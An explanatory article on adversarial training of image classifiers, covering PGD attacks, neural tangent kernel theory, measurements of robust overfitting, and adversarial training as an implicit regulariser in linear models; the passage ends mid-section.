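# Adversarial training as implicit regularisation and the decay of robust generalisation

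## What are adversarial training and the kernel view of a neural network?

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. A network that classifies images combines the pixel values of a picture with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to produce a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. Standard training adjusts the parameters until the scores agree with the labels on a set of example pictures. Adversarial training does the same, except that an attack first alters each picture, within a set limit, to make the network misclassify it. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, rate adversarial training the strongest defence in practice. However, accuracy under attack on new pictures often rises and then falls as training continues. One proposed explanation replaces the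 network with a kernel method, a far simpler model for which a single formula describes the whole course of training.

### Attacks, budgets and the training objective

An adversarial example is an input that the network gets wrong even though it lies very close to an ordinary input that the network gets right. If x is a picture, written as a list of pixel values, and δ is the change an attacker makes to it, then the perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ. Researchers mostly measure this size in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel value by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, so a large change to one pixel value leaves less room for changes to others.

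Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.031 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 values by that much produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.7. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would rule out this change but allow a shift of 0.5 in a single value, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move each pixel value by more than half the scale can turn any picture uniformly grey, so a sensible budget stays below that level.

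The same paper gives adversarial training its standard form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, y for the correct label and L for the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the trainer chooses parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. If the inner maximum is small for some picture, no attack within the budget can make the loss on that picture large, whatever method the attacker uses.

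Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a real network, so researchers usually approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD runs as follows.

1. Start at a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each pixel value, this gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
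3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. Project: if a pixel value now lies further than ε from its original, put it back at the edge of the budget.
5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times.

In symbols, one round is x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇x L) ), where Π is the projection. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient rather than its sign, and the projection shrinks δ back to length ε. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because it takes only one step, of length ε, from the original picture.

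Adversarial training alternates between using PGD to perturb a batch of training pictures against the current network and updating the parameters once on the perturbed batch. PGD starts afresh on each new batch. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10. Danskin's theorem says that for a smooth loss and an exact inner maximum, the parameter gradient at the perturbed picture gives a descent direction for the whole min-max objective. Neither condition holds here, because common networks have kinks in their activation functions and PGD only approximates the maximum. The justification is therefore empirical, in that the adversarial loss falls steadily during this training.

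### An accuracy needs its attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Robust training accuracy measures this on the training images, and robust test accuracy measures it on images the network has never seen. In robust overfitting, robust test accuracy falls while robust training accuracy keeps rising.

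A robust accuracy figure is interpretable only if the attack is reported with it. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps, with the same perturbation budget for every attack. Each figure under attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist.

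The limit can be very loose. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences and found that seven appeared robust only because their gradients gave the attack no useful direction. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one in part. Ordinary PGD adversarial training was not among the seven. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the example of a published CIFAR-10 network whose scores were so large that the gradient of the usual loss rounded to zero almost everywhere, so PGD had no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the network's decisions, restored the gradients and gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

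Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning: two improved versions of PGD, a third attack that also uses gradients, and one that only queries the network's outputs. On more than 50 published models, it gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and a version that needs slightly more computation did so in all but one. For 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports robust test accuracy under AutoAttack. By 2022 it covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). A curve of robust accuracy against training time therefore needs the same attack at every point, and even then a stronger attack might change its shape.

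### Regularisation

Large networks usually have many more parameters than training examples, so many parameter settings fit the training data equally well but can behave very differently on new data. Regularisation is anything that steers training towards some of these settings rather than others.

Explicit regularisation adds a term to the objective. Ridge regression, for instance, adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the parameters, and so prefers small ones. In implicit regularisation, the starting point, the optimiser or the way the network scales its outputs determines which solution training reaches, without any added term. The resulting preference is called implicit bias. Early stopping, which ends training before the loss reaches its minimum, is also a form of implicit regularisation. It leaves the objective unchanged but acts like a penalty, and for kernel methods the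 two are almost exactly equivalent.

### From gradient descent to a kernel

Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Theorists prefer gradient flow, the idealisation with infinitely small steps, in which training time t runs continuously and dθ/dt = −∇θ L. Suppose the network has a single output f_t(x) at time t and trains on M inputs x_1, …, x_M with labels y_1, …, y_M, under the squared loss ½ Σ (f_t(x_i) − y_i)². The chain rule then tells us how the output at any input x moves, whether or not x belongs to the training set:

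df_t(x)/dt = − Σ_i Θ_t(x, x_i) · (f_t(x_i) − y_i)

where Θ_t(x, x′) = ∇θ f_t(x) · ∇θ f_t(x′)

The function Θ_t is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), introduced by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. A kernel scores how similar two inputs are, and the NTK bases this score on whether the same parameter changes move the outputs at both inputs. If the score for two pictures is large and positive, a training step that raises the output on one also raises the output on the other. If the score is zero, correcting the output on one picture does not change the output on the other, to first order.

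This holds exactly for a network of any width under gradient flow, but it is of limited use so far because the gradients depend on the current parameters, so the kernel changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel of a fully connected network stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. In the same limit, the kernel at random initialisation converges to a fixed one that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial parameters. The proof that it stays constant assumes a smooth activation function and a training signal whose total size stays bounded, which squared loss guarantees.

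A network with one hidden layer of n neurons shows why the kernel freezes. Write it as

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ_j a_j φ(w_j · x)

with φ the activation function. Because of the factor in front, the gradient with respect to any one weight is of order 1/√n, and over a given stretch of training each weight moves by about that much. The movement of one neuron then changes the output by about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n. There are n neurons, and their pushes add up to a change of ordinary size, so the network does learn. The kernel, however, is an average over the neurons of terms that depend on each neuron's own weights. Those weights have hardly moved, so the average hardly moves either.

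A network's kernel tends to change less during training when the network is wider. Jacot and colleagues trained networks of widths 500 and 10,000 for 200 steps on a toy problem. The narrower network's kernel grew visibly, while the wider network's stayed almost fixed. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) measured the change on 128 handwritten digits after more than 130,000 steps. The theory bounds the change by a multiple of 1/√n, where n is the width, but the measured change shrank faster, at a rate closer to 1/n.

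### The linearised network and its formula

If the parameters barely move, a first-order expansion around their starting values ought to describe the network well. This expansion is the linearised network:

f_t^lin(x) = f_0(x) + ∇θ f_0(x) · (θ_t − θ_0)

The linearised model is linear in the parameters, though not in x, and its kernel is constant by construction. Lee and colleagues proved that under squared loss the gap between a network and its linearisation is of order 1/√n throughout training, provided the learning rate stays below a threshold and the limiting kernel has no zero eigenvalues on the training data. Linearisation turns a non-convex problem in the parameters into a convex one. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes the theory as one of the most successful tools for analysing how networks train and generalise.

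With a constant kernel one can solve for the whole course of training. Let X be the training inputs, y their labels, Θ the M × M matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and Θ(x,X) the row of kernel values between a new input x and each of them. The errors on the training set, r_t = f_t(X) − y, obey dr/dt = −Θ r, so r_t = e^(−Θt) r_0. Inserting this into the equation for f_t(x) and integrating over time gives

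f_t(x) = f_0(x) − Θ(x,X) Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−Θt)) (f_0(X) − y)

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left, starting with the errors the untrained network makes on the training set. Multiplying these errors by I − e^(−Θt) gives the part that training has removed by time t. Θ(x,X) Θ⁻¹ then extends these corrections to the new input according to its similarity to each training input, and the formula subtracts the result from the network's initial output.

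The matrix exponential can be worked out separately for each eigenvector of Θ. An eigenvector is a pattern of errors across the training set that the kernel only rescales, by a factor λ, its eigenvalue. The error along each pattern shrinks as e^(−λt), independently of the others, so patterns with larger λ shrink faster. Jacot and colleagues computed the leading eigenvalues for 512 handwritten digits as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078 (they average the loss over examples, which divides every eigenvalue by the number of examples). At time 100, about 1% of the error along the first pattern would remain, compared with 90% along the second. Halving the error takes roughly 15 units of time for the first pattern, 640 for the second and 890 for the third.

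By time t, the network has therefore fitted the patterns whose eigenvalues are well above 1/t and has barely fitted those well below it. Ridge regression with the same kernel and a penalty of strength μ has a similar effect, leaving a fraction μ/(λ + μ) of the error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ. The remaining error depends on λ differently in the two methods, but 1/t and μ both set the scale below which patterns are mostly left unfitted. Jacot and colleagues used this to motivate early stopping, since the patterns with small eigenvalues are typically noisier.

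As the training time t goes to infinity, e^(−Θt) vanishes and the network fits every training label exactly, including any noise. Averaged over random starting points, its prediction becomes Θ(x,X) Θ⁻¹ y, which is the limit of kernel ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero. In the kernel view, this is the implicit bias of long standard training. *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (Fu and Wang, 2023) starts from the same formula and derives an adversarial counterpart in which a matrix that depends on the attack replaces t.

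Finite networks can follow the linear theory closely. Lee and colleagues found good agreement for a five-layer network of width 2,048 on 256 pictures, and for a wide residual network (a standard image architecture) with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. The discrepancy shrank with width and grew with dataset size. However, under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, some of the scores grow without limit, and the gap between a network and its linearisation can become much larger late in training.

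### What a frozen kernel leaves out

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) used the term lazy training for the regime in which a model behaves like its linearisation throughout training. They attributed it to scale more than to width. If a model's output is multiplied by a large constant, the parameters need to move only a little to change the output as required, so the gradients stay nearly the same. Almost any model whose output starts near zero can be made lazy this way. In a wide network, the factor 1/√n, where n is the width, has the same effect even if this isn't intended. With a factor of 1/n instead, the neurons of a two-layer network still move during training as its width goes to infinity.

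When the weights move significantly, the kernel changes, and with it the network's measure of similarity between inputs. This is feature learning, in which the network's internal representation adapts to the task. It does not happen in the lazy regime, where the error patterns and their eigenvalues are fixed before training begins, and training only affects how much of each pattern is removed.

When Chizat and colleagues trained two widened convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, training in the lazy regime instead of normally reduced test accuracy from 91.0% to 56.7% for one and from 89.7% to 61.7% for the other. Lost features probably don't explain the whole drop, since the lazy networks reached only 55% and 61% on their own training data, which suggests very small eigenvalues and slow fitting. Chizat and colleagues also cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%, but they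 concluded that the wide networks that perform well are far from the lazy limit. This is compatible with the close agreement that Lee and colleagues observed, because a wide network can be set up to track its linearisation even if the best networks don't work that way.

A frozen kernel leaves few ways to explain robust overfitting. The explanation can involve the order in which the network fits fixed patterns and how the attack changes that order, but not a representation that becomes robust early in training and later deteriorates.

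## Does robust accuracy fall when adversarial training runs too long?

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust test accuracy peaked partway through adversarial training and then fell considerably. They named this robust overfitting, and later work on the subject mostly starts from their measurements. In standard training, by contrast, a large network's accuracy on new pictures tends to keep improving even after the network fits every training picture, so practitioners usually train for as long as they can.

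### The original measurements

Rice and colleagues trained more than 75 networks. On CIFAR-10, they typically trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and attacked every training picture with ten steps of PGD. They started the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, at 0.1 and divided it by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Most runs used a ResNet-18, a fairly small residual network, but the main ℓ∞ result on CIFAR-10 comes from a Wide ResNet, which has many more channels per layer.

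They repeated the experiment on SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-100 (100 classes instead of ten) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). On ImageNet, they continued training robust networks that others had published.

Their figures are robust errors, which are 100% minus robust accuracy. In the table, "best" is the lowest robust test error of any checkpoint, and "last" is the average robust test error over the final five epochs.

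| Dataset | Budget | Best robust error (%) | Last robust error (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
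| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

Robust error rose in all eight settings. The ImageNet figures are the most striking but the least reliable. The final ℓ∞ robust error on ImageNet had a standard deviation of almost nine percentage points over the last five epochs, and Rice and colleagues give three different values for the ℓ2 budget (76/255, 128/255 and 3). The ImageNet networks also got worse at classifying unperturbed images (clean error rose from 37.0% to 50.5% in the ℓ∞ run), so their decline was not specific to robustness.

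On CIFAR-10, extra adversarial training raised robust error under the ℓ∞ attack by 8.2 points, while clean error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%. Anyone who monitored only clean accuracy would have concluded that the extra training had helped.

Picking the best checkpoint by its test error explains only about 0.2 points of its lead, far less than the rises in the table. Some of the lead could be luck, because the checkpoint's error is the minimum of many noisy measurements on the test set. To check this with a ResNet-18, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training pictures and picked the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on those before looking at the test set. That checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the one that did best on the test set.

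### Early stopping and the comparison with TRADES

The obvious response is to keep the network from when robust accuracy peaked. On CIFAR-10, this lowers robust error from 51.4% to 43.2% for the ℓ∞ budget and from 31.1% to 28.4% for the ℓ2 budget.

In the ℓ∞ setting, plain PGD training with early stopping did as well as TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. TRADES uses a loss that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack, and its reported robust error of 43.4% had been considered a substantial improvement over plain PGD training.

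The two figures come from slightly different attacks, and comparing the networks under the same attack favours plain PGD training even more. Under the 20-step attack from the TRADES work, the early-stopped PGD network had an error of 42.3%, against the 43.4% published for TRADES. Under the somewhat stronger attack that Rice and colleagues used, the errors were 43.2% and 45.0%. TRADES also relied on early stopping, as its public code ends training after 76 epochs, one epoch after the first drop in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES for a full 200-epoch schedule, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end.

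Part of the apparent progress before 2020 therefore came from differences in when people stopped training. Rice and colleagues also tried several standard remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights and stronger data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), but none on its own did better than early stopping.

### The role of the learning rate

On CIFAR-10, robust test error falls slowly for the first 100 epochs, then drops sharply when the learning rate is cut from 0.1 to 0.01. Soon afterwards it starts to rise and continues rising until the end of the run. This timing makes the sudden change in the learning rate a plausible cause of the rise.

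Rice and colleagues tried four smoother learning-rate schedules on a ResNet-18. One lowered the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs in a 500-epoch run. Another interpolated linearly between 0.1 and 0.01, a third followed a cosine curve down to zero, and a cyclic schedule raised the rate to 0.2 before reducing it to zero. Robust error still eventually rose under all four, though more gradually, and the best checkpoint was worse than with the abrupt schedule. The sudden drop thus seems to explain the quality of the best checkpoint much more than the decline that follows. Consistent with this, using a rate of 0.006 instead of 0.01 after the drop lowered the best robust error from 46.7% to 46.0%, but the network still overfitted afterwards.

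Training on SVHN started at a learning rate of 0.01, and robust accuracy began to fall before that rate had changed, in the ℓ2 run as early as the ninth epoch. Rice and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting begins once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs were below it from the start. Small steps plausibly let the network fit the peculiarities of individual perturbed images, while large steps keep disrupting that fit.

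A training schedule can avoid the decay by ending before it sets in. Rice and colleagues trained a network against one-step FGSM attacks for 50 epochs with the cyclic schedule, and its final robust error was 53.2%. A 200-epoch run with the abrupt schedule reached 53.7% at its best checkpoint but ended at 59.8%. The decay returned when they lengthened the 50-epoch run, so it was in effect early stopping with the stopping time chosen in advance.

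### Larger networks decay too

Robust overfitting seems to conflict with double descent, a pattern often seen in standard training. As a network grows, its test error falls, rises around the size at which it can just fit the training set, and then falls again. Researchers cite the second fall to explain why very large networks generalise well. Longer training also lets a network fit its data more closely, so one might expect it to reduce test error in the same way.

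Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer Wide ResNets of many widths. The robust error of the final networks followed a double descent as width increased, but at every width the best checkpoint had clearly lower robust error than the last. With a width factor of 10 (a multiplier on the number of channels), the best and last robust errors were 43.2% and 51.4%. With a factor of 20, the largest network their hardware could handle, they were 41.8% and 48.8%. Doubling the width improved both checkpoints but narrowed the gap only from 8.2 to 7.0 points. Width and training time therefore have separate effects, even though both increase what a network can fit.

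This matters for the kernel theory, which describes infinitely wide networks. The Wide ResNets do not approach that limit in any controlled way, but they show no sign that robust overfitting goes away as networks grow.

### More training pictures

More data makes a much larger difference. Rice and colleagues saw a hint of this when they added 500,000 unlabelled web photographs and used a standard classifier to label them. The best robust error of a ResNet-18 fell to 40.2%, and the error mostly stopped rising as training continued. But it fluctuated between epochs over a range of almost ten points, so the final networks still averaged 47.1%.

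In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) systematically varied the amount of extra data. The extra pictures came from a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise step by step, starting from random noise. The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so the extra data included no new photographs. The classifier was a Wide ResNet trained with the TRADES loss. Each run lasted 400 epochs of 50,000 pictures, regardless of how many generated pictures were available. The next table gives robust test accuracy, not error, under 40 steps of PGD.

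| Generated pictures | Epoch of the peak | Best robust accuracy (%) | Last robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 55.66 | 46.47 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 56.96 | 50.02 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 59.85 | 54.95 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 61.69 | 60.32 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 63.85 | 63.69 |
| 1 million | 394 | 64.67 | 64.50 |
| 50 million | 395 | 65.35 | 65.23 |

Adding generated images shrinks the drop in robust accuracy after the peak from 9.2 points to almost nothing, and the peak moves to the end of the run. Under AutoAttack, the drop is 9.1 points without generated images and zero with 500,000, so a weakness of PGD does not explain the result.

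In the table's runs with up to a million generated pictures, 30% of each batch was original and 70% generated. Over 400 epochs, the network therefore trained on each generated picture about 140 times if there were 100,000 of them, and about 28 times if there were 500,000. It trained on each original picture about 120 times in either case. Since the number of training steps was the same throughout, the decay depends on how often the network trains on the same limited set of pictures, and is not a simple function of how long training lasts.

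Longer runs support this reading. Without generated images, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.2% to 46.2% in a 400-epoch run and from 53.9% to 45.8% in an 800-epoch run. The peaks came at epochs 86 and 88, although the two runs were then at quite different points in their gradual schedules. Wang and colleagues trained with 20 million generated images for up to 2,400 epochs, and final robust accuracy rose with the length of the run, from 64.8% after 400 epochs to 68.39% after 2,400. The longest run peaked at 68.43%, so stopping it early would have gained only 0.04 percentage points.

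However, as Wang and colleagues added training images, robust accuracy on the training set fell, and they concluded that the network was too small to make use of all the data. So the networks whose robust test accuracy did not decay had not come close to fitting their training sets. It remains open whether it would decay if they did fit them, after far more epochs or with far more parameters, and this matters for any theory about very long training.

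Training on generated images has since become the usual way to reach the highest robustness scores. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call it arguably the most effective approach to robust overfitting so far. They list a robust accuracy of 71.3% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images. Adding their own loss term raises this to 72.0%. A Wide ResNet trained for 200 epochs without generated images reached 55.3%.

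Their ImageNet results, for a budget of 4/255, also improve with generated data, though by less. Four million generated images raised the robust accuracy of one transformer from 51.6% to 54.9%, and that of a convolutional network from 49.4% to 54.3%. Both networks had already been pretrained extensively on other data. All these scores describe a single network from each run, so they are weak evidence of how much robustness the run lost after its peak. The pairs of checkpoints from Wang and colleagues are better evidence of that loss.

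### Optimisers

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, also affects the decay, though much less predictably. Most adversarial training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient computed on each batch. AdamW rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradient. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts the update to be about equally strong in all directions.

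Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, compared the three on CIFAR-10 in 100-epoch runs, lowering the learning rate one third and two thirds of the way through each run. The table shows robust accuracy at the best and last checkpoints for networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255. ViT-B and ViT-L are vision transformers. The best checkpoint is the one that did best on a small validation set, so the last can occasionally beat it on the test set.

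| Network | SGD, best → last (%) | AdamW, best → last (%) | Muon, best → last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 45.81 → 41.73 | 39.64 → 38.63 | 43.86 → 43.68 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 44.11 → 37.23 | 42.47 → 41.38 | 46.71 → 43.81 |
| Wide ResNet-34-20 | 41.12 → 39.17 | 42.59 → 40.91 | 46.58 → 46.76 |
| ViT-B | 30.97 → 26.15 | 12.12 → 12.93 | 30.36 → 19.93 |
| ViT-L | 34.26 → 25.61 | 12.85 → 6.13 | 31.79 → 23.03 |

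On the three convolutional networks in the upper rows, robust accuracy falls less with Muon than with SGD, and on the widest it does not fall at all with Muon. On ViT-B it falls by 10.4 points with Muon, more than twice as much as with SGD. Yan and colleagues conclude that Muon speeds up robust training early on but does not remove robust overfitting, and they recommend early stopping for Muon too.

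AdamW appears to decay very little on the convolutional networks. On the Wide ResNet-34-10 it ends four points above SGD, despite a lower peak. But this advantage is doubtful because it depends on the attack. When Yan and colleagues attacked the ResNet-18 with 100 steps of PGD, robust accuracy under AdamW fell from 41.8% to 36.7%, a larger drop than the 4.3 points under SGD. On the transformers, AdamW hardly learned to resist attacks. When Yan and colleagues write that AdamW "gradually narrows the gap", they mean that it partly catches up with Muon, which learns much faster at first, not that the gap between its own best and last checkpoints shrinks.

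A fourth optimiser, sharpness-aware minimisation, computes each gradient at slightly perturbed weights. With it, robust accuracy went from 46.1% to 46.2% on the Wide ResNet-34-10 and did not decay on ViT-B either, although the ViT-B peak was lower than with SGD.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the update rule, because the same nominal learning rate produces steps of very different sizes under different optimisers, and the experiments with schedules suggest that step size itself matters. The figures also show no trend with network size. Under SGD, the three convolutional networks, with 11, 48 and 193 million parameters, lost 4.1, 6.9 and 2.0 points respectively.

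The study does establish that large drops still occur with current methods. The clearest case is a ResNet-50 that Yan and colleagues trained on ImageNet against a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks (an ℓ1 budget caps the sum of all the changes to a picture). Its robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks fell from 22.2% to 8.4% under SGD and from 19.0% to 9.3% under Muon. They tested on 2,000 pictures, enough to rule out chance as the explanation for drops this large.

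### A different gap in prompt tuning

Some newer work uses similar terms for a different problem. Vision-language models such as CLIP classify a picture by comparing it with short texts like "a photo of a dog". Prompt tuning keeps the large network fixed and trains only a few vectors, which replace the words around the class name. Adversarial prompt tuning trains these vectors on perturbed pictures, which takes far less computation than adversarial training of the whole network.

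Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, tuned prompts for CLIP on some of the classes in Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, and then tested on both those classes and the remaining ones. On new pictures from the classes used in tuning, the loss under attack stayed stable or fell. On the unseen classes, the loss under attack rose as tuning went on, and the gap between it and the clean loss kept widening. Chen and colleagues call this "robust generalization overfitting" and distinguish it from robust overfitting, in which the test loss rises on the same classes that the network trained on.

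In this study, robustness did not transfer to new categories, but this form of adversarial training also did not show the usual decay in robust accuracy. The small number of adjustable parameters may explain the absence of decay, but so may CLIP's enormous pretraining set, and the experiment does not separate the two.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Robust overfitting is also distinct from catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in robust accuracy that can occur when researchers save computation by training with one-step attacks such as FGSM. The network sometimes learns to resist the one-step attack without becoming robust to other attacks.

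Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch, while the network continued to resist the FGSM attack it was training on. In a repeat of the run with more frequent checkpoints, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over 100 batches as robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%. Over the same batches, the cosine between the direction of the one-step attack and the direction PGD found fell from 0.82 to 0.00, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The network was by then in effect training on harmless perturbations, because the one-step attack had stopped finding damaging ones.

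The two failures need different tests. Attacking the training pictures with enough steps of PGD reveals catastrophic overfitting. Three steps were not enough in Pan's experiment, where accuracy under that weaker attack rose to 86% during the collapse. Robust overfitting shows up only on new pictures, because the network really has become more robust to the usual kinds of attack on the training pictures.

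A single run can be at risk of both collapse and a slow decay in robust accuracy. When Rice and colleagues trained against FGSM on their long schedule with the recommended step size of 10/255, the network eventually collapsed. With a step size of 7/255 it did not, but its robust error still rose gradually from 53.7% to 59.8%. Preventing the collapse did not stop the slow decay, so a weak training attack cannot be the general cause of robust overfitting.

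### How much robustness the decay removes

The decay is milder when the perturbation budget is smaller. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares ℓ∞ budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10, and the decline is more severe for the larger budgets and much milder at 2/255. This fits the smaller drops that Rice and colleagues saw for ℓ2 budgets on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets are not directly comparable.

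*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined the test pictures that a ResNet-18 classified correctly under attack at its best checkpoint but not at its last, for both PGD training and TRADES. The last checkpoint still classified these pictures correctly when they were unperturbed, but it could withstand only smaller perturbations than the best checkpoint could. The paper attributes this decline to the fitting of noise in the training data.

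Robust accuracy commonly falls when adversarial training makes many passes over a dataset of ordinary size, across datasets, architectures and optimisers. Training on enough generated images can prevent this fall for thousands of epochs. Some changes to the training objective also make the last checkpoint as robust as the best one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports this result for a reformulated attack.

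The fall is also usually partial. After 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues' Wide ResNet still classified 48.6% of test images correctly under attack, whereas a network given standard training has almost no robust accuracy against attacks of the same strength. Fu and Wang argue that a very wide network trained adversarially for very long reaches the same solution as standard training. If something similar holds for networks of practical size, these runs stopped well before reaching that solution.

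## In what sense is adversarial training a regulariser?

Fu and Wang claim that long adversarial training can end at the standard solution. Whether it can depends on what the attack adds to the objective. For a linear model, adversarial training is exactly standard training with a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty is inside the loss, whereas ridge regression would add it as a separate term.

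### The penalty in a linear model

A linear classifier gives an input x the score w·x, a sum of the input's coordinates weighted by w, and predicts the label y = +1 or −1 from the sign of the score. The margin y(w·x) is positive if the prediction is correct. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε adds δ to the input, which changes the margin by

y(w·δ) = Σ_j y w_j δ_j

The attacker can choose each δ_j separately between −ε and ε, and the most damaging choice is −ε · y · sign(w_j). Coordinate j then lowers the margin by ε|w_j|. The total reduction is ε‖w‖₁ for every input, where the ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

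The logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). It falls as the margin grows, so the perturbation that hurts the margin most also hurts the loss most. Adversarial training therefore minimises

Σ_i ln(1 + exp(−y_i w·x_i + ε‖w‖₁))

The inner maximisation has gone, and with it any need for PGD.

Under squared loss, y can be any number and the attacker tries to move the prediction as far from it as possible. A perturbation can shift the prediction by up to ε‖w‖₁ either way, so the attacker pushes it further in the direction in which it is already wrong:

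max over δ of (y − w·(x + δ))² = (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)²

For other kinds of budget, the dual norm replaces ‖w‖₁. It measures how far a perturbation of size one can shift w·x, and for ℓ2 attacks it is the ordinary length ‖w‖₂. If a classifier puts a weight of 0.01 on each of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 lowers every margin by about 0.95, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lowers it by about 0.28. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) derives the logistic and squared-loss formulas from one theorem about convex losses.

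### How it differs from ridge regression and the lasso

The lasso replaces the ridge penalty μ‖w‖₂² with μ‖w‖₁, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. To compare both methods with adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks, write r_i for the error y_i − w·x_i, expand the square and average over the training examples:

average of r_i² + 2ε‖w‖₁ · (average of |r_i|) + ε²‖w‖₁²

The term 2ε‖w‖₁ · (average of |r_i|) works like a lasso penalty that gets stronger the worse the model fits the data. The term ε²‖w‖₁² remains even when the fit is perfect.

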